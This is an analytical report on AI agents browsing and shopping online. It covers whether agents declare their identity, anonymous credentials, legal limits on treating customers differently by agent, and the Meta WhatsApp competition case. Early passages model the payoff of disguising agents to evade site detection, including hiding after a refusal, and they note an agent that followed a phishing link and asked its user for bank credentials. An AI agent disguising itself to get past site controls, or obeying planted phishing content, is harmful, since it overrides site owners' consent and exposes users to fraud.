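A calculation shows why a provider might be tempted to hide its agents' identity. Suppose a successful visit is worth 1 to the provider, and sites admit 60% of the agents that declare themselves. Declaring is then worth an average of 0.60 per attempted visit. A hidden agent gets in unless the site detects it, in which case the provider loses 0.5, for example through lost trust or a wider block.

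If *d* is the chance of detection, hiding is worth (1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × 0.5, or 1 − 1.5 × *d*. Hiding is better than declaring when *d* is below about 27%, where the two are equal. Hiding is worth 0.70 at a 20% chance of detection and 0.25 at 50%, where declaring is much better.

| Chance of detection | Hiding | Declaring, if sites admit 60% | Declaring, if sites admit 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
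| 20% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Sites can therefore encourage agents to declare themselves without improving detection. At a 20% chance of detection, declaring is the better choice for an agent once sites admit more than 70% of declared agents. To achieve this through penalties alone, sites would have to raise the penalty for detection from 0.5 to more than 1.

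If a site admits no declared agents, an agent gains nothing by declaring itself, so it does better to hide if its chance of detection is below 67%. Amazon's shop comes close to this case for outside shopping agents.

The calculation so far assumes that a provider chooses one approach and keeps to it, but Cloudflare accused Perplexity of declaring first and hiding only after a refusal. At a 20% chance of detection, this approach earns 0.60 from the visits that sites admit, plus 0.70 on each of the 40% that they refuse, for a total of 0.88. Even at a 50% chance of detection, it earns 0.70, more than honest declaration. Admitting more agents makes refusals rarer but does not remove the incentive to hide after a refusal.

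The penalty would have to reach 4, eight times the original figure, to remove the incentive to hide at a 20% chance of detection. A single shop can hardly impose that, since it can at most stop serving the agent. A company like Cloudflare can come much closer, because removal from its list affects the provider's declared visits to many sites at once. A site that has just refused a declared agent may also watch for its return, which raises the chance of detection.

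All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody seems to have published the share of declared agents that sites admit, and detection varies greatly with the harness and the site's tools, as the browsing experiments showed. If caught hiding an agent, OpenAI or Google would risk losing access to much of the web, while a start-up that isn't on any list of recognised agents has little to lose. An agent in the user's own browser is harder to recognise by its network address than one in a data centre, so its provider has more reason not to declare it.

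A provider's decision to hide its agents also affects other providers. *reCAPTCHA and agents*, a presentation to the IETF working group, describes AI agents as "guilty by association", because sites have mostly encountered automation through abuse. If hidden agents make sites more suspicious, and sites then admit only 40% of declared agents instead of 60%, hiding becomes worthwhile up to a 40% chance of detection instead of 27%. More providers would then hide their agents, and sites would have even less reason to trust the rest.

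The presentation argues that users, agents and sites share the goal of getting users' tasks done. That is plausible for a Shopify merchant that earns money from each sale, but less plausible for a site that relies on advertising revenue or a shop that competes with the agent's provider.

### Reasons to let agents stay anonymous

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) argue that identifying bots precisely lets sites exclude those that serve the public. A housing or employment website could block a bot that checks for discrimination, a government website could block one that tracks law enforcement, and a shop could block one that compares prices. They also want people to be able to collect web pages automatically without giving their names.

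Signed identities also help attackers and sellers who want to tailor a page to one company's agent. A signature identifies the provider, not the model, but many providers rely on a few models, so knowing the provider narrows the possibilities considerably. A signature is also more reliable than a guess from browsing behaviour, and the site receives it with the first request, before sending anything.

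Rescorla and Barnes propose a credential that shows an agent meets certain conditions without revealing whose agent it is. The provider first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the provider is a real company and has agreed to behave well. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement. When the agent visits a new site, it proves mathematically that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The site, or a service acting for it, then issues a credential with a usage limit, such as 1,000 requests a day. The agent can use that credential on later visits, and the site can't use it to link those visits.

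Such a credential would let a site treat agents differently from people while making it much harder to treat one company's agent differently from another's. But a site can still refuse everyone from a particular anchor, so if OpenAI were an anchor's only customer, the credential would reveal the provider. Fingerprints and network addresses would also identify many agents.

When agents are anonymous, the site can limit each agent's requests, but it cannot keep lists of approved and banned agents or check how a particular agent has behaved. If an anonymous agent placed fraudulent orders, the shop could not name the company responsible. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge these drawbacks and note that their design is at an early stage and has had little security analysis. The working group gave their proposal and the signing protocol 40 minutes each at its July 2026 meeting, according to the IETF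 (2026) agenda. It adopted the signing protocol in September.

### Reasons to make agents identify themselves

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues for disclosure. When someone uses a cloud agent, the website sees the agent but not the person. The post lists 14 resulting problems, including disputed purchases, password abuse and articles fetched without anyone seeing the ads. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that almost all of them fall on websites.

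Cloudflare argues that users and sites should have the same obligations to each other whether or not the user acts through an agent. A shop can ban a customer who commits fraud in person, so it should be able to ban one who does so through an agent. Cloudflare has added a code called a Hashed User ID, which represents one account behind a shared agent. If one of Muse's users abuses a shop, the shop can act against that user's code and keep serving Muse's other users.

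This helps honest users, who would otherwise suffer for others' misconduct, but it also departs from the signing protocol's rule against identifying individuals. Such a code protects privacy only if it differs from site to site. If every shop received the same one, they could compare records and follow a person across the web without learning their name.

Disclosure also respects the consent of site owners, such as publishers that have refused AI agents, because a disguised agent overrides their choice. This argument is weaker when the refusal causes harm, as when a landlord's website blocks a bot that checks for discrimination. It is stronger when an agent works inside a customer's account, where it can mistakenly spend money or expose personal data, and where the site may need to warn the customer.

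A site cannot rely only on agents identifying themselves, because some won't. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to check signatures where they exist and to add safeguards to important actions, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These safeguards work equally well when the site can't tell whether a person or an agent is clicking, or which company made the agent. They would not replace lost advertising revenue or stop someone from copying articles.

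These arguments support different amounts of disclosure. To adjust its advertising counts, a publisher needs to know only that the visitor is automated. To resolve a fraudulent order, a shop needs a party accountable for it, such as the provider or an anchor that knows the provider. Hardly any of these purposes requires the model's name.

### What the model says when someone asks

A seller's agent can ask a buyer's agent which model it is. The signature does not identify the model, so the reply depends on the model's training and on its instructions from the company that built the product.

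The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, allows Claude to decline to reveal which model a product runs on. It also allows a company that builds on Claude to give it a different name and personality. But Claude should not actively deny that it is Claude or imply that it is some other model, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A shopping assistant called Robin that runs on Claude could therefore tell a seller that it can't discuss its underlying model, but not that it runs on GPT.

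Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest with people and agents it is not working for, such as the other side in a negotiation. A seller that asks which model it is dealing with should get either a true answer or a refusal, although a refusal might suggest the model is Claude if other companies' models usually answer.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gave developers somewhat more room in its 2025 versions. Under those versions, the model was supposed to play a persona when a developer asked for one, unless the deception could harm the user's interests. That exception gives the seller much less protection than the user, who may be happy for the seller not to know which model the agent uses.

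Companies can have ordinary reasons to keep an agent's underlying model confidential. They may not want competitors to know their suppliers, or they may switch between models and prefer customers to know the product by one name. Refusing to name the model is like sending no signature, but naming a different company's model is like using a false user-agent string, and it could make that company look responsible for the agent's mistakes.

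Even a model that hasn't been told to hide its identity can give the wrong name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, a 2024 study of 27 language models, found identity confusion in about a quarter of them. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often called itself ChatGPT. The small models that Del Giudice and colleagues tested were also often wrong about which model family they belonged to.

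A model makes such mistakes because it has no built-in way to look up its own name and has to get it from its training or its instructions. Text from the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and a model trained on enough of them may continue the pattern. Developers may also choose a model's name after most of its training is over. The companies behind today's leading models may have largely fixed this for their own products, but the studies above do not test those models.

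An agent that names the wrong model is therefore not necessarily lying. Even a correct answer doesn't prove identity, because anyone can instruct a model to introduce itself as Claude, just as anyone can type ClaudeBot into a user-agent string. A provider that wants its agent to answer accurately can put the correct name in the agent's instructions and update it whenever the model changes. A counterparty that needs to be sure would still need confirmation from the provider, such as a signed statement naming the model. Web Bot Auth lets agents sign additional headers, so a provider could include such a statement in one, but sites don't have to read it.

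## Laws against unequal treatment and how far they reach

Shopping sites treated customers differently based on their software before AI agents began to shop. In 2012 the travel site Orbitz showed some Mac users more expensive hotels than Windows users, and in 2014 researchers at Northeastern University checked 16 sites for similar practices. These are the closest precedents for a shop that treats Claude's users differently from ChatGPT's, although both involve people shopping directly rather than through an agent.

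### Mac users at Orbitz

Orbitz found that Mac users spent $20 to $30 more a night on hotels than PC users, when its average booking was about $100 a night, and it began to use this to rank search results. *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* (Mattioli) describes tests in which The Wall Street Journal ran the same searches on Macs and PCs. The hotels on the first page of results were about 11% more expensive on a Mac for Miami Beach and 13% more expensive for Baton Rouge. The results were the same on both for Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston.

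Orbitz said it never showed two people different prices for the same room, and anyone could sort the list by price. It was therefore steering customers, not practising price discrimination. Steering can still cost customers money, because few people look far down a list. Orbitz's chief executive, quoted in Justia's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012), said 25% of customers booked the first hotel listed and half booked one of the first five.

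### The audit of 16 shopping sites

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues write in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* that Orbitz dropped the practice after a month. Their audit covered ten general retailers and six travel sites. They sent identical searches from automated browsers that posed as ordinary customers and differed in one trait, such as the operating system in the user-agent string. Each test also included two identical browsers, to measure how much the results varied for reasons unrelated to that trait.

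| Site | Customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Travelocity | iPhone and iPad users | About $15 less on roughly 5% of hotels |
| Home Depot | Users of mobile browsers | More expensive products in the search results |
| Home Depot | Android users | Different prices on about 6% of products, 41 cents higher on average |
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logged-in members | About $12 less on roughly 5% of hotels |
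| Expedia and Hotels.com | Randomly chosen groups | Costlier hotels near the top for some groups |

The audit reported no site that treated Macs differently from Windows computers, and Travelocity gave lower prices to people using Apple mobile devices. The researchers also had 300 people run searches on their own computers. Some saw prices hundreds of dollars higher, but their browsers and operating systems didn't explain which people saw them.

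Expedia assigned visitors at random to groups with different search results. It put the browser that claimed to run Windows 7 in one group and the one that claimed to run a Mac in another. Without the twin browsers, the researchers could have concluded that Expedia sorted customers by operating system. Someone who tests a shop with one run of ChatGPT and one run of Claude could make the same mistake.

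### Who loses when a shop refuses an agent

A website that refuses an AI agent could wrong the user, the agent's provider or the agent itself. If Amazon blocks the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, most users can still shop there by hand, so they lose time and perhaps a better deal. The loss is much greater for people who can't easily use the website without help. Perplexity loses a reason for people to choose its browser, a commercial harm that falls mainly under contract and competition law. The Assistant has no legal rights, and the Ninth Circuit treated it as a tool in Amazon's computer-access case.

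A Supreme Court decision about a human agent suggests that any discrimination claim would belong to the user. In *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006), John McDonald sued Domino's for racial discrimination over its contracts with his company, under a law that gives everyone an equal right to make contracts. The court rejected his claim because the contracts belonged to the company, and the right to make contracts doesn't include a right to arrange them for someone else. A provider whose software arranges its customers' purchases would probably face the same objection.

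### Perplexity's argument and the reply

In a 2025 blog post about Amazon, Perplexity argued that businesses had "no right to discriminate against users based on which AI they've chosen", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*. Perplexity reasons that its Assistant visits a site with the user's own credentials and permissions. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes a shorter version of this reasoning, "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user."

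According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity also argued that privacy and freedom of choice depend on a right to choose the technology that represents you. This has some appeal, since people have long sent friends and assistants to shop for them. But Perplexity also wanted the AI assistant to be "indistinguishable from you". Shops could then neither discriminate between agents nor trace a harmful purchase to the agent that made it.

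Shopifreaks, a newsletter for online sellers, replied to Perplexity that AI has no rights and that websites can already choose which browsers they work with. The first point doesn't answer Perplexity's argument, which is about the rights of users. The browser comparison is stronger, because a business in the United States can generally choose whom it deals with and how, unless a law forbids its reason for the choice. For example, a shop that takes cards but not cheques isn't discriminating, in the legal sense, against customers who want to pay by cheque.

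Amazon's security objections concern how an agent works, not who is using it. In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) cited a news report on security audits in which Comet followed a link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank login details. In its complaint, as quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon also objects on commercial grounds that customers who use Comet may miss the "individualized shopping experience" that Amazon has spent decades building.

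Perplexity's sentence is therefore a proposal rather than a description of current law. Existing laws could support it only if their bans on unequal treatment covered choice of agent.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Title II of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Customers of hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places | Unequal service because of race, colour, religion or national origin |
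| Section 1981, a US law that dates from 1866 | Anyone who makes or tries to make a contract | Refusal or worse terms because of race |
| Unruh Civil Rights Act, California | Customers of any business in the state | Unequal service because of traits such as sex, race, religion or disability |
| Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act | Disabled customers | Unequal service, and refusal to make reasonable changes |
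| Robinson-Patman Act, United States | Businesses | Unequal prices for goods that may harm competition |
| Section 349-a, New York | Consumers in New York | Prices set with personal data, unless a notice says so |
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Mainly consumers | Unfair or deceptive practices |
| Geo-blocking regulation, European Union | Customers from EU countries | Unequal access or terms because of nationality or place of residence |

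### Civil rights and public accommodation law

None of the three civil rights laws at the top of the table forbids unequal treatment based on choice of agent. Title II also doesn't cover ordinary shops, so it would be more relevant to a hotel's booking page than to Amazon. Section 1981 covers shops but prohibits only racial discrimination. Under *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), claimants must show that they would have been treated better if their race had been different. A claim against a shop that blocks Comet's Assistant for everybody would clearly fail this test.

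Section 1981 fairly clearly bars businesses from setting prices by race, because it covers the terms of a contract, including the price. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985) that discounts for women at car washes and bars violated the Unruh Act. Hannak and colleagues nonetheless wrote that it was unclear whether a business may set prices by race, religion or gender.

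The Unruh Act is the best basis for arguing that the law protects a customer's choice of agent, because courts have applied it to some personal traits that it doesn't list. *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) limited the Act's reach by upholding landlords' policy of accepting only tenants who earned at least three times the rent. The court reasoned that the Act protects personal characteristics, not financial status, and that claimants must generally prove intentional discrimination. A customer can change agents in a few minutes, so choice of agent looks much more like choice of browser than like religion or sexual orientation.

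The Act applies to websites. In *White v. Square* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that people can sue if they visit a site intending to use it and find that its terms exclude them, even if they never sign up. So a Comet user wouldn't need to attempt a purchase before suing Amazon, but would have to persuade a court that the Act protects choice of agent, a question no court appears to have considered. A successful claim brings at least $4,000 in damages.

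### Agents as disability aids

Disability law comes closest to protecting the use of an agent. A customer who is blind or can't use a mouse may be able to buy through an agent when the shop's own pages are too difficult to use. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their rules when a disabled customer needs them. It also forbids conditions that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the business can show that those conditions are necessary. The customer doesn't have to prove that the business meant to discriminate.

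*Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012) shows how this could work. Tina Baughman, who had muscular dystrophy, wanted to use a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, at Disneyland, which did not allow them. Disney argued that she could use a wheelchair or a scooter instead. The Ninth Circuit found this too narrow a view of what a disabled guest needs. It held that Disney had to take reasonable steps to give her an experience like that of other guests, but could still exclude Segways if it proved that they were unsafe.

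A customer could similarly argue that a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, is a poor substitute for an agent that can complete the purchase. The shop would then need evidence that the agent is unsafe, and a general dislike of outside agents would not be enough.

This argument might not hold for every shop, because the Ninth Circuit applies Title III to a website only if it is connected to a physical place, such as the Domino's restaurants in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019). Other federal appeals courts disagree about this requirement. In California, Title III would therefore apply more easily to Walmart's website than to the website of a retailer without stores. Amazon is a harder case because it owns physical shops but its main shop exists only online.

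Even a successful claim might not protect the customer's choice of provider. The shop could probably keep blocking Comet's Assistant if it allowed another agent that worked equally well for the customer, or if it made its own pages easy enough to use. The customer would have a better case if only one company's agent had a feature they needed, such as reliable voice control. No court seems to have decided whether an AI agent counts as an aid under the Act.

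### Unequal prices between competing businesses

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts price discrimination, but Hannak and colleagues note that it targets manufacturers and distributors, not businesses that sell to consumers. People who buy boots for themselves don't compete with one another, so charging Claude's users more would not cause the harm to competition that the Act covers.

Suppose a wholesaler charges $45 a pair to a shoe shop whose purchasing agent runs on model A and $40 to a competing shop nearby whose agent runs on model B. The shop that pays $45 could have a claim if the difference may harm competition. The wholesaler could defend itself by showing that the other shop cost less to serve, or that it had to match a rival's offer. Having sorted its customers by model would not be a defense, because the Act doesn't require any particular motive.

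Under the Act, the choice of agent could matter even though it isn't a protected trait. But the Act covers only goods, so it wouldn't apply to the fees publishers charge AI companies to read web pages.

### New York's notice and the bans on personalised prices

Unlike the civil rights laws, New York's pricing law depends on the data used to set a price, not on the customer's race or sex. New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) requires a business that shows a consumer a price set by an algorithm using that consumer's personal data to add this notice: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The state's attorney general enforces the law and must first order the business to stop. If the business doesn't stop, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. Insurers and many financial companies are exempt.

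A federal court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge and called the notice "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*.

Whether the law covers a price based on choice of agent depends on its definition of personal data, which includes anything that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a specific consumer or device". Millions of people use ChatGPT, so the name alone doesn't identify a customer. But if a shop records in a customer's account that she uses ChatGPT, it has linked that fact to a specific person. An agent in her Chrome browser could also be linked to her device because it runs there, while an agent in the cloud runs on the provider's. A shop could therefore have to give the notice to some users of an agent but not to others. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

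Even when the law applies, the notice may not reach the user. It has to appear near the price in words that an average consumer can easily see and understand, but an agent may read the page and report only the total. The law also doesn't cover ranking. If a shop showed Claude users more expensive products first, as Orbitz did with hotels for Mac users, it would not have to tell them, because the price of each product would be the same for everyone.

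New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. It would ban prices based on personal data such as browsing history or income, but Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it (Wilson Sonsini, *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). Penalties could reach $5,000 for the first violation and $20,000 for each later one (Loeb & Loeb, *One Fair Price Act*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Rachel May, said in a statement that the data companies use to set prices includes "device type, and even device battery level" (Messineo, *Senator Rachel May Advances Consumer Protection Bill Targeting Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). An agent's name is similar to a device type, but she did not mention agents.

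The text published by the New York State Senate exempts price changes that come only from genuine discounts. A shop could try to use this exception by setting a high list price and giving one provider's users a discount.

Other places have passed bans. Maryland and Connecticut were the first two states to do so, according to EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). New Jersey's governor signed a ban on 23 July (ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026). New York City's council approved one on 12 November despite objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera's *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*, 2026). New York was the second city to pass such a ban (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). The published summaries of these laws describe bans on the use of personal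 data and don't mention AI agents.

### The Federal Trade Commission's warnings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has no general power to ban personalised prices. But its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) warned that hiding the personalisation is likely to be unfair or deceptive where people reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. A business should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used. Telling customers only that they have a "specially selected" price would probably mislead them.

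Sidley's *Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that the FTC's definition includes prices based on inferences from personal data. In one of the FTC's examples, a ride-sharing company sees that a customer has none of its competitors' apps on their phone, guesses that they won't compare prices, and charges them more. A shop that charged more because an agent's model rarely checks other shops would be making the same kind of guess.

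The FTC also expects people to use the disclosure to avoid the higher price, for example by choosing another retailer or browsing privately. A customer who learned that a price depended on their agent could switch agents. But the FTC has not decided whether fully disclosed personalised pricing can be unfair, so a shop that openly charged Claude users more might not break federal law.

The statement is a non-binding warning, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a business broke an existing law. Comments were due by 25 September, and the FTC doesn't seem to have published a final version. On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information about their personalised pricing, which may show how common it is.

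Since 2022, EU consumer law has similarly required online traders to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. This rule doesn't depend on any protected trait, so it could cover prices that vary with the customer's agent if a court considered them personalised.

### The EU's geo-blocking regulation

The EU's geo-blocking regulation, in force since 2018, stops shops from refusing customers or giving them different terms because of their nationality or where they live. It doesn't cover different treatment based on which agent a customer uses. Under its payment rule, a shop can choose which card brands to accept, but if it accepts Visa, it can't refuse a customer's Visa card because a bank in another EU country issued it. By the same logic, a shop could refuse all of OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't refuse them only when the customer lives in Portugal.

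The regulation could apply incidentally to an agent that runs in the cloud. Suppose a customer in Lyon uses an agent whose server is in Dublin, and a French shop redirects it to the Irish version of the site because of its network address. According to the regulation's preamble, a network address can serve as a substitute for a customer's location, and the shop may not redirect customers on that basis without their consent. The customer could reasonably argue that the redirect broke this rule. If the shop instead blocked every data-centre address to keep out bots, the regulation wouldn't help, because the block would have nothing to do with where anyone lives.

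### Choice of agent as a proxy for a protected group

A shop can charge one racial or religious group more on average without knowing any customer's race or religion. Suppose it charges €10 extra to customers who use a particular AI agent, and 60% of one ethnic group and 30% of another use that agent. The first group pays an average of €6 extra per person and the second pays €3, although everyone who uses the agent pays the same surcharge.

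In most of the United States, this gap would not be enough to win a case against a shop. Section 1981 and the Unruh Act generally require intentional discrimination, and a person from the other group with the same agent would also have paid €10 extra. The gap could still serve as evidence. If the shop's emails showed that it had chosen to surcharge this agent because of who uses it, the shop would be using the agent as a proxy for ethnicity, and the surcharge would be intentional discrimination.

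In some areas of US law, a practice with unequal effects can be unlawful even if no one intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court confirmed this for housing in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). If a landlord's website blocked an agent that one ethnic group used far more than others, applicants could challenge the block. They would have to show that the block caused the unequal effect, and the landlord could answer that it served a valid purpose, such as preventing fraud. The human rights laws of New York City and Washington, DC, extend this approach to shops and other businesses open to the public.

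EU law also applies this rule to shops, through a 2000 directive on racial equality that covers goods and services. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a practice that was neutral on its face. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, but under two metres up elsewhere. The company said this was to prevent tampering. The court held that such a practice could be discriminatory unless the company had a legitimate aim and its method was appropriate and necessary. It also allowed a claim by a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma.

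A European shop with the €10 surcharge would therefore need a good reason for it. If the agent's orders led to €10 more in fraud losses than other orders, the shop might be able to justify the surcharge. Its case would be much weaker if it had only found that this agent's users would pay more. The claimants would first need reliable figures on who uses which agent. The 60% and 30% used here are invented.

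Many gaps of this kind fall outside civil rights law because they follow income. Mattioli reports average household incomes of $98,560 for Mac owners and $74,452 for PC owners, so Orbitz's ranking tended to steer richer people towards more expensive hotels. Wealth is not a protected trait under the laws in the table, and the court in *Harris* rejected an attempt to add it to the Unruh Act. If an expensive agent mostly has rich users, a surcharge on them would be hard to challenge as discrimination, though the new pricing laws might forbid it or require the shop to disclose it.

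### A law that protects the choice of intermediary

No bill or court decision in the United States or the EU appears to directly address discrimination based on which AI agent a customer uses. But EU banks already must follow a rule much like the one Perplexity wants for shops. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, customers can use another company's app to make payments from their bank accounts. The bank must not make those payments slower or more expensive than ones the customer orders directly, unless it has objective reasons.

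In return, the company behind each app must hold a licence and identify itself to the bank every time, and the bank can refuse access if it has good evidence of fraud or unauthorised use. A similar law for shops would give Perplexity's users a right to choose their agent, but the agent could no longer be "indistinguishable" from the user.

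## WhatsApp's exclusion of rival AI assistants and the effects on competition

Under competition law, some AI companies have already gained part of the access that Perplexity wants from shops. In October 2025 Meta barred rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban that December. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, told Meta to restore rivals' free access while it investigates.

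### What Meta banned

WhatsApp's business interface lets a company connect its software to the app so that customers can message the company there. By 2023 AI companies were using the interface to offer assistants inside WhatsApp. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were available there, along with smaller assistants such as Luzia, from the Spanish company Elcano, and Poke, from a Californian start-up called The Interaction Company. Poke is an agent as well as a chatbot, because it connects to a user's email and calendar and can reschedule meetings or book trips.

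The new clause, as quoted in the Italian Competition Authority's decision (2025), prohibits AI providers from using the interface when AI is "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", and Meta decides "in its sole discretion" when that is so. The ban therefore depends on the kind of service, not the model. ChatGPT had to leave WhatsApp, but a restaurant can still use an AI assistant to take orders, even one that runs on GPT.

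Companies give their names when they open a business account, so Meta didn't need to detect rivals. The ban applies equally to all rival assistants but not to Meta's own, which makes it a much clearer case of unequal treatment by provider than Amazon's refusal of shopping agents.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Meta starts to build its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries |
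| 22 July 2025 | Italy opens an investigation into that integration |
| 15 October 2025 | Meta's ban takes effect for new AI providers |
| 25 November 2025 | Italy extends its investigation to the ban |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens its own case, covering the European Economic Area except Italy |
| 22 December 2025 | Italy orders Meta to suspend the ban, and announces this two days later |
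| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect for providers already on WhatsApp |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta formal charges |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee and extends its case to Italy |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |
| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes its full decision |

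Brazil's competition authority also took action in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

The Commission's order will last until its investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta said it would appeal, and no court seems to have ruled on the order as of early December 2026. The Commission found that Meta appeared "at first sight" to have broken the law and that waiting for a final decision could cause serious and irreparable harm, but it has not yet made that decision.

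### How control of WhatsApp could decide which assistant people use

People use WhatsApp because their friends and family do, so Meta can shut out rival AI assistants without losing many users. Anyone who wants an assistant inside the app then has to use Meta's. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the exclusion as a probable abuse of Meta's strong position in messaging to gain ground in the market for AI assistants.

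A temporary advantage could become permanent if assistants get harder to leave. Someone who uses Meta AI for two years, for example, may not switch to Luzia in 2028, even if Luzia is back on WhatsApp by then. The Italian decision quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors in April 2025 that he doubted people would use several agents for the same things. He also expected an assistant's memory of earlier conversations to become "somewhat more of a differentiator".

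EU law does not normally make a dominant company share what it has built. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper group did not have to deliver a competitor's paper through its home-delivery network, because the competitor could manage without it. But in a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens, the court held that when a company develops a platform for others to use as well, refusing a rival access can be illegal even if the rival could manage without it. The owner can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

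The Commission describes WhatsApp's interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties". Meta had promoted AI chatbots on WhatsApp since 2022, and its February 2024 terms placed no limits on them. Meta also charged chatbot providers for messages. Elcano told the Italian authority that its payments to Meta for Luzia grew from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million in little over a year. In November 2024 Meta made these messages free for all businesses, expressly including conversations with AI.

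Refusing rivals access differs from self-preferencing, in which a platform admits rivals but gives its own service a better position. The Italian case began with self-preferencing. Meta AI had its own button in WhatsApp's search bar, while rivals had to wait for users to add them as contacts. The Commission's order restores rivals' access but leaves Meta's button in place, so a rival that returns to WhatsApp is still at a disadvantage.

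The EU also has a newer law for large platforms, the Digital Markets Act, but Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that the act's obligations did not fit this case. The act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging services, and an AI assistant isn't one.

### Measured losses and predicted ones

The best evidence that WhatsApp matters to rival AI assistants comes from attempts to move their users to other apps. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to Luzia's own app in 2024, monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. OpenAI told the Italian authority that when it encouraged ChatGPT's weekly WhatsApp users to switch to the ChatGPT app before the ban, only a tiny share did. Most of these WhatsApp users had never tried ChatGPT anywhere else.

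Both companies wanted the authority to act, so they had reason to emphasise their losses. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025, four months before Meta announced the ban, is more persuasive. It lists "counter Meta's distribution advantage" as a defensive reason to be on WhatsApp. Meta's executives had also told investors that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of the company's other apps.

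These figures show that assistants lose users when they leave WhatsApp, but not that Meta AI gained those users or that competition between assistants weakened. In November 2025, while ChatGPT was still on WhatsApp, Meta AI already had between 500,000 and 1 million daily users there in Italy, compared with between 50,000 and 500,000 for ChatGPT (the authority published only ranges). That lead cannot be an effect of the ban, but it could come from Meta AI's prominent button.

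Elcano forecasts that, under the ban, at most 20% of Luzia's WhatsApp users would follow it to another channel in a pessimistic scenario, and 25% to 50% would in an optimistic one. The Commission's main concern, that the whole market could tip towards one assistant, is also a prediction. An order of this kind is designed to prevent harm before anyone can measure it.

The ban lasted less than two months for established providers, from 15 January to 4 March, and the paid access that replaced it lasted about three months. Comparing users before, during and after these periods, in countries with and without an order, would be a good way to measure the effects, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

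### Meta's defence

A Meta spokesperson defended the ban partly by saying that these chatbots had strained systems that Meta never built to handle them, as Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) reports. Meta also said that the interface exists to help businesses serve their own customers, and that AI companies can reach people through app stores and websites.

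The load argument has some merit, because a person may exchange far more messages with a general assistant than with an airline. But it supports a limit or a charge better than a complete ban. OpenAI offered to help pay for running the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. The Italian authority found that neither the offer nor the request had any result.

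Several successful assistants, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, were never on WhatsApp, which supports Meta's claim that companies can do without it. Elcano replied that this is true of companies with other ways to reach people, and that the ban mainly hurts companies that have none. Gemini can rely on Google's other products, but Poke was designed to work inside messaging apps. The Interaction Company argued that it would lose most of its users if it moved Poke to a separate app.

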